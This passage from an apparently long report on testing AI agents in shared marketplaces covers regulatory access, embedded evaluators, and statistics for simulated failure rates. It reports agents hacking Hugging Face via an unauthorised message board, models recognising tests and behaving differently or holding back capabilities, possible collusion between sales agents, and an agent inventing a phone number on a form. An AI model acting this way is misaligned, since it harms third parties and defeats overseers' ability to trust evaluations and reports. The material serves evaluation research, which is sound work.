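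The marketplace operator can make data sharing a condition of entry. It could require every agent to declare its model and version, carry an identity and use a common reference number. Reid and colleagues recommend that such agreements require companies to share monitoring data and report incidents to one another. However, an operator that earns a fee on every order may hesitate to exclude a provider that brings in a fifth of its orders. Strict terms could also drive agents to the ordinary web page, where they can pass for human customers.

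Large buyers have some influence too. A government department that buys agents for thousands of staff could require incident reports and joint tests in its contract. The hotel chain probably couldn't, but it could choose a provider that already takes part. It could also agree to share its own records, which would remove one of A's reasons for refusing.

### What European law can require

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that make general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if that information is insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. These powers have applied since August 2026, and a company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,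 whichever is higher.

These articles concern models, so they would apply more directly to the company that made provider A's model than to A's shopping agent. The Commission can also supervise a system if its provider made the underlying model. It could send the same questions to several model companies and compare their answers. But neither article requires companies to connect their agents for a test or to give their traces to outside researchers.

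The Act also requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. A failure that only left a few hundred towel orders unfilled would not qualify. The reports go to the authorities, and testers have no right to see them.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to what someone testing an ecosystem needs. Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), including Amazon's store. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. A national regulator checks the application and sends the request to the platform. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

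If the towel marketplace were large enough, one such request could cover all four providers' agents, because the operator holds records of all their dealings. The researchers would see searches, messages and orders, but not the agents' standing instructions or memory, and they could tell the providers apart only as well as the operator can. The operator can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, if it proposes an alternative.

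The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU. The Act lists harm to consumer protection among these risks, but not price collusion or failed orders, so a researcher who wanted to study high prices set by sales agents would probably have to apply on consumer protection grounds.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which AI companies use independent auditors or evaluators.

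Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's models could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. The evaluators act as a trusted third party, although Anthropic picks them itself.

Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

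Even METR still has no access to customer data. That may not matter much for assessing a model's dangers, but it rules out most of what a tester would want for simulating a market, because the traces of real encounters are largely customer data.

In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine efforts to control them. The agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work.

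Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only the models and documents OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily, but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge.

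METR is the only evaluator that both OpenAI and Anthropic have named. In principle, it could compare how the two companies record failures or propose a common format for traces, though it would presumably need permission from both to combine what it learns. Its assignments are separate, and neither involves putting the two companies' agents in one market. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. At Anthropic, METR does risk assessments.

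### The investigation after the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gave outsiders a rare look at a failure involving many agents. OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises.

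Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first allowed them two days and later invited them back twice. The investigators also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

Besides the difficulty of access, the investigators had so much material, covering 26 June to 13 July, that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Someone investigating the towel market would first have to combine four companies' logs, and would then have the same problem analysing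 them.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that to investigate such an incident thoroughly, investigators should be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. OpenAI could grant all of this for its own agents. If agents from A, B and C had caused a failure together, investigators would need the same permissions from three companies, any of which could refuse.

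The July investigation therefore covered many agents but only one provider. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI likewise work on one company's systems at a time. Researcher access under the Digital Services Act is the only power or arrangement described here that could cover several providers' agents through a single request, and researchers would see those agents from the outside.

### Money for outside research

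Funders have begun to pay for research on these problems. The $10 million funding call that Google DeepMind and its partners opened in June 2026 covers testbeds, the behaviour of agent networks, infrastructure for identity and reputation, and oversight of agents already in use. Funding in the last two areas could support work on shared identities and on monitoring across companies.

Projects can receive up to $300,000 in the smaller tier or up to $1 million in the larger one, and projects in both tiers last one or two years. If every project received the maximum, the fund could pay for about 33 small projects or 10 large ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's selection criteria include a clear reason why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Data sharing meets this criterion well because each provider gains so much by leaving it to the others.

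Money doesn't give researchers access to the records, however. A university could apply together with a provider willing to contribute traces, but the published terms don't require any provider to do so. Google DeepMind is both a funder and a provider, so it could set an example by offering some of its own traces.

Applications for the $10m funding call closed in August. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the Cooperative AI Foundation promised to name the recipients in autumn 2026. In late October, its blog still listed no awards from the call.

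## Judging how much a result shows

A test can support one of three claims about a failure: that it can happen, that it happens at roughly a certain rate, or that it will not happen. These claims need very different evidence, and people often confuse them.

A tester needs only one run to show that a failure can happen, provided that the failure wasn't a logging mistake and someone can reproduce it. But the run proves this only for the agents that took part. If two stand-ins pay twice for the same towels, the tester has a reason to check whether provider A's real agent does too.

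Estimating how often a failure happens takes many independent runs with a realistic mix of agents, tasks and conditions. If the failure never appears in those runs, they still only put an upper limit on its rate. Showing that it will never happen takes an argument that covers every case, for example that an order can't be paid twice because the payment system refuses a second payment with the same order number.

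| Approach | It can happen | It happens about this often | It will not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented models | For the stand-ins only | In the simulated market only | No |
| Proxy agents and simulated users | For the stand-ins, and for the real agent if it does the same when the tester recreates the situation | Only where the tester has compared the proxy with the real agent | No |
| Reference agents | For the provider's own agent | In encounters with the references only | Only if a proof covers every agent that could enter |
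| Joint tests | Yes | For the tested versions and conditions | No |
| Shared data | Yes, because it has happened | If the records include the number of encounters and the provider looked for failures | No |

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to estimate the rate in deployment. If a test finds no failures, this estimate is zero whatever the factor, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. The right factor is hard to know until someone has compared earlier simulations with what happened in deployment.

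### What a small number of runs can rule out

If a failure has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
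| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method for evaluating AI systems, found no false alarms among 20 components and claims only that the false-alarm rate is below 13.9 per cent. It warns that this limit applies only to the kinds of component it tested. Similarly, 300 clean runs of the towel market support the 1 per cent limit only for the agents and conditions in those runs.

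To show that a failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 runs if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good will make the system seem safer than it is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead offers an upper limit on the failure rate that stays valid however often the tester checks it.

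That limit applies to kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet. A classic way to estimate the chance that the next run produces a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 3,000 runs produce 40 kinds of failure, six of which occur only once, the estimate is 6/3,000, or 0.2 per cent.

A few hundred runs without a failure can be good evidence about common failures but provide almost no evidence about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how well such results distinguish a failure rate from one half as high. A clean result in 520 trials is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent.

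A skilled attacker can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Suppose an attack works 90 per cent of the time on a vulnerable agent and 10 per cent of the time on a robust one. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely if the agent is robust. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean trials with ordinary prompts to get as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But the tester has to know both success rates. If the attack works equally well on robust and vulnerable agents, its failure is no evidence either way.

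### Why one simulated world counts as one run

One run of a simulated market with 200 shopping agents gives one independent result, not 200, because the agents affect each other. If the first few buyers empty a merchant's stock, everyone else faces the same shortage. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) treats a million data packets recorded in one network simulation as one experiment observed a million times. It recommends reducing each run to one number, such as the share of orders left unfilled, and calculating intervals from those numbers.

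By this standard, each town in Emergence World's published figures is a single observation, even though its agents took thousands of actions. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) instead ran a simulated online forum 30 times with different random seeds, because early chance events can change how a simulation turns out.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) measured how much agents in the same run depend on one another. Each run had eight copies of one model. In some runs the copies talked for 30 rounds about dividing a budget, and in others they didn't talk. All the copies answered a personality questionnaire before and after. The answers of the copies that talked changed more, by about 0.18 points per trait, although the questions had nothing to do with the budget.

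The correlation between agents in the same run was as high as 0.129. At that level, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones, and the formula used earlier for groups of forecasters makes 200 agents worth fewer than eight independent ones. In some set-ups, however, the correlation was slightly negative. Conversation may not be the main cause of the change, because copies that wrote alone for the same number of steps showed about three-quarters of it. The run is still the right unit to count, because its agents share a history.

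Separate runs can depend on one another too. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) repeated the checks on programs written by coding agents and found no new rejections. For one group of programs, covering 25 tasks, the upper limit on the rejection rate was 4.95 per cent if the programs were independent. If only the tasks were independent, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection was 11.29 per cent. Similarly, if failures in the towel market depend mostly on the script, 400 runs based on ten scripts may be closer to ten observations than to 400.

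These intervals cover only chance, not the effect of the tester's choices. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The researchers gave the agents the same character description as prose, a bulleted list or a table. The format change with the largest effect shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points, but shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. They ran each version 30 times, but more runs of a single version would not have revealed the effect of the format.

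### One scenario with three different results

A hypothetical test of double payments in the towel market has five agents in each run, the shopping agents from providers A to D and one merchant's sales agent. The merchant's payment confirmation arrives late in 1 run in 20, and a run fails if any shopping agent pays twice. The tester runs the scenario 400 times with rented models and 400 times with the real agents. In the reference version, each of the four providers runs its own shopping agent 100 times among reference agents.

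| Version | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented models | 2 in 400 | 0.5% | 0.06% to 1.8% |
| Reference agents | 0 in 400 | 0% | 0% to 0.75% |
| Real agents | 9 in 400 | 2.25% | 1.0% to 4.2% |

The rented models' two failures, against none for the reference agents, are little evidence that their failure rates differ. If the rates were the same, two failures would land in the same version half the time. A split as uneven as the real agents' nine failures to the reference agents' zero would happen only about 4 times in 1,000, so the real agents very probably fail more often than the reference agents. It is less certain that they fail more often than the rented models, since chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 6 per cent of the time.

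Several explanations besides chance are possible. The real scaffolds may contain a rule that the stand-ins lack, or the reference merchant may handle repeated orders better than the real one. The real agents may also have received more late confirmations because they ran on their providers' servers. The tester should first read the nine failed runs and check how often confirmations were late in each version. In this example, late confirmations were equally common in each version, and all nine failures came after a late confirmation.

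To find the cause, the tester replaces one real agent at a time with its stand-in and leaves everything else unchanged. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a classic simulation of housing segregation, where a language model makes part of one agent's decision. The paper's software keeps running both versions until the estimates are as precise as the researcher requires.

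At a failure rate of 2.25 per cent, each swap would need hundreds of runs. The tester can save most of them by making the confirmation late every time:

| Agent replaced by its stand-in | Failures in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Provider A's | 0 |
| Provider B's | 17 |
| Provider C's | 20 |
| Provider D's | 16 |
| The merchant's | 1 |

The failure nearly disappears when a stand-in replaces either A's agent or the merchant's, so it seems to need both. The tester then starts with five stand-ins and puts back only those two real agents. Of 40 runs, 19 fail, so the two agents are enough to cause the failure. The logs show that A's agent resends its order after a minute without a reply, and the merchant's agent treats the repeat as a new order. The reference merchant ignores repeated orders, so the reference test couldn't have revealed this.

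Swapping can mislead in other cases. If two agents can each cause a failure alone, replacing one leaves the other to cause it, so the tester has to replace both together. A stand-in can also cause failures of its own. An unchanged failure rate after a swap doesn't show that the stand-in behaves like the real agent, because errors at different points can cancel out (*agent-risk*, 2026).

The tester should report all three results separately. Combining them into 11 failures in 1,200 runs would give a rate for a market that doesn't exist. The main finding is that the tested versions of the real agents paid twice in 9 of 400 runs when 1 confirmation in 20 was late, and that A's agent and the merchant's together reproduced the failure. The tester can't give a rate for the live market until the operator counts how often confirmations are late there.

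After A fixes its agent, 40 clean runs with late confirmations would still allow for a failure rate of up to 7.2 per cent in those conditions. If 1 confirmation in 20 is late, such failures would affect at most 0.36 per cent of all orders. It would take more than 800 clean ordinary runs to establish the same limit.

### What can undermine a joint test

Even the real agents may behave differently if they recognise a test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) cites work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research that documents this across several generations of models. In a simulated market, an agent could recognise the test from merchants with no history, unusually tidy records or prices that never change.

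More runs don't solve this problem. Kaur explains that if a model decides it is being tested and follows one strategy from then on, repeated runs mostly measure that strategy. If A's agent recognised the test in 360 of 400 clean runs and behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 would be evidence of its usual behaviour, and the upper limit would rise from 0.75 to 7.2 per cent. In practice, the tester wouldn't know which runs to leave out.

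Testers can compare how an agent behaves in a realistic simulation and in an obviously artificial one, and search the logs for remarks about being tested. If the agent behaves better in the artificial one, testers should distrust the good results. If it behaves the same in both, it may have recognised both as tests or neither, so records from the live market are a better check.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could publish an iPhone app, and they told the agent that it was being evaluated. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knows about the test. Telling the agents wouldn't work in a test of whether sales agents collude, because they could choose not to collude while being tested.

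Agents can also have capabilities that a test doesn't bring out. They may hold back deliberately, or need more time, money or tools than the tester provides. While waiting ten days for Apple's decision, the agent in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment started, without being asked, to hand status checks to subagents and keep shorter notes, and its running costs fell from $35 to $3 an hour. A test lasting an afternoon would have missed this. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that short tests can miss behaviour that emerges as agents adapt to one another.

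The agents may also change after testing. With monthly updates, as in the earlier example, the chance that all five agents are still the tested versions after ten days is only about 13 per cent. Version changes can also spoil a comparison during a study. Zheng and colleagues disclose that their DeepSeek runs with conversation used a different model name from those without it, and that they hadn't recorded the exact versions. The difference between those runs could therefore come partly from the model.

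Finally, agents change the market they enter. Merchants may rewrite their listings to attract shopping agents, and thousands of new agents may slow the payment system. In the double-payment example, 45 per cent of runs with a late confirmation failed. If the extra traffic increases late confirmations from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4, the overall failure rate rises from 2.25 to about 11 per cent without any change to the agents.

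### When a result should expire

A test report should give an expiry date and list the events that would end its validity sooner:

- a provider changes the model or scaffold of a tested agent
- the population mix moves outside the range that the tester tried
- the marketplace changes its payment system, its message format or the tools it offers
- a failure occurs in the live market that the test should have caught.

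Failure rates and upper limits should expire at the first of these events. A demonstrated failure stays useful longer, because providers can turn it into a quick check after every update. If the old double-payment fault came back at its previous rate, ten runs with late confirmations would miss it only about 1 time in 400. Those runs wouldn't reveal new faults, so the full test still needs repeating, probably more than once a year in a market with monthly updates.

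### Are these simulations worth the effort?

Akkil and colleagues compare ordinary tests of agents to exams, with a clear task and a score within hours. They argue that coalitions, gradual changes in behaviour and the influence of one company's agents on another's appear only when agents run together for weeks. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the makers of Emergence World consider the simulation the best way to see how AI can behave in the real world. But their chief executive, Satya Nitta, has said the results are not a direct forecast, according to the Bosnian newspaper Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*.

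Reid and colleagues say simulation may be the best tool for examining a system's dynamics before deployment, but that toy scenarios and simplified tools can make its results a poor guide to real behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation believes a shortage of realistic, reproducible testbeds is holding back research. It wants the testbeds it funds to come with a principled account of when to trust their results.

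Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should claim no more from a simulation than its robustness checks support. A simulation needs modest checks if it is used to suggest an idea, stronger ones if it is used to explain why something happens, and the strongest if it is used to guide policy. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* similarly warns that a language model's quirks can produce group patterns that only look plausible.

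Both papers are about simulating human societies, so part of their criticism is weaker for a market of AI agents, where one language model stands in for another instead of for a person. But the sensitivity to wording may be an even bigger problem in such a market. If the layout of an instruction can change cooperation by 76 points, a tester who can't see provider A's instructions has little idea which version of the simulation resembles A's agent.

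Kapoor and colleagues argue for open-world evaluation, which gives agents a few long tasks in real settings and has people study the logs closely. They say benchmarks can overstate what agents can do, because developers can train for any task precise enough to score automatically. Benchmarks can also understate it, because an agent may fail over an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested.

In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took about 45 minutes to build a simple breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple, which approved it ten days later. The agent needed human help once, after losing track of its login details, which was avoidable. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the researchers discovered this only by reading the logs. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app.

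An open-world version of the towel test would give A's agent real money and send it to real merchants. It could uncover problems that no simulation includes, but it would provide little evidence of how often they happen. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a few runs can't establish reliability or rank agents, and that other groups may be unable to repeat them. At $1,000 each, 400 runs would cost $400,000. No one could responsibly send 20,000 agents to a real merchant to see whether its stock runs out.

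Kapoor and colleagues present their method as a complement to benchmarks, and it would complement simulations equally well. A simulation is worth running if it finds failures with few resources and someone then checks them with real agents. In the double-payment example, the two failures with rented models were a useful warning even though the rate was wrong. A simulation is much harder to justify if its main purpose is to produce a clean result for a safety report.

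### Checklist for reading someone else's test

- Does the report claim that a failure can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that it won't happen? Does the evidence support that claim?
- Which agents were real, and what replaced the others? Look for exact versions and dates.
- What counted as a failure, and did the tester decide this before the runs?
- How many runs were there, and how did the tester choose them? *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0 per cent without a total may not even mean zero. Two failures in 1,000 runs also round to 0 per cent.
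- Did the tester count independent runs, or count agents, messages and repeated attempts at the same task as if they were independent?
- Does the report give an interval, or an upper limit if there were no failures?
- Did the result survive changes to the wording, the scaffold and the population mix?
- If stand-ins failed, did anyone try the same situation with the real agents?
- Could the agents have recognised the test, and did anyone look for signs of this?
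- When did people step in, and why? Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention.
- Can outsiders read the logs? A score alone would not have revealed the invented phone number.
- Which combinations of agents did the tester leave out, and which providers refused to take part?
- What did the test cost, who paid for it, and could a provider block or edit the report?
- When does the result expire, and has any tested agent changed since?
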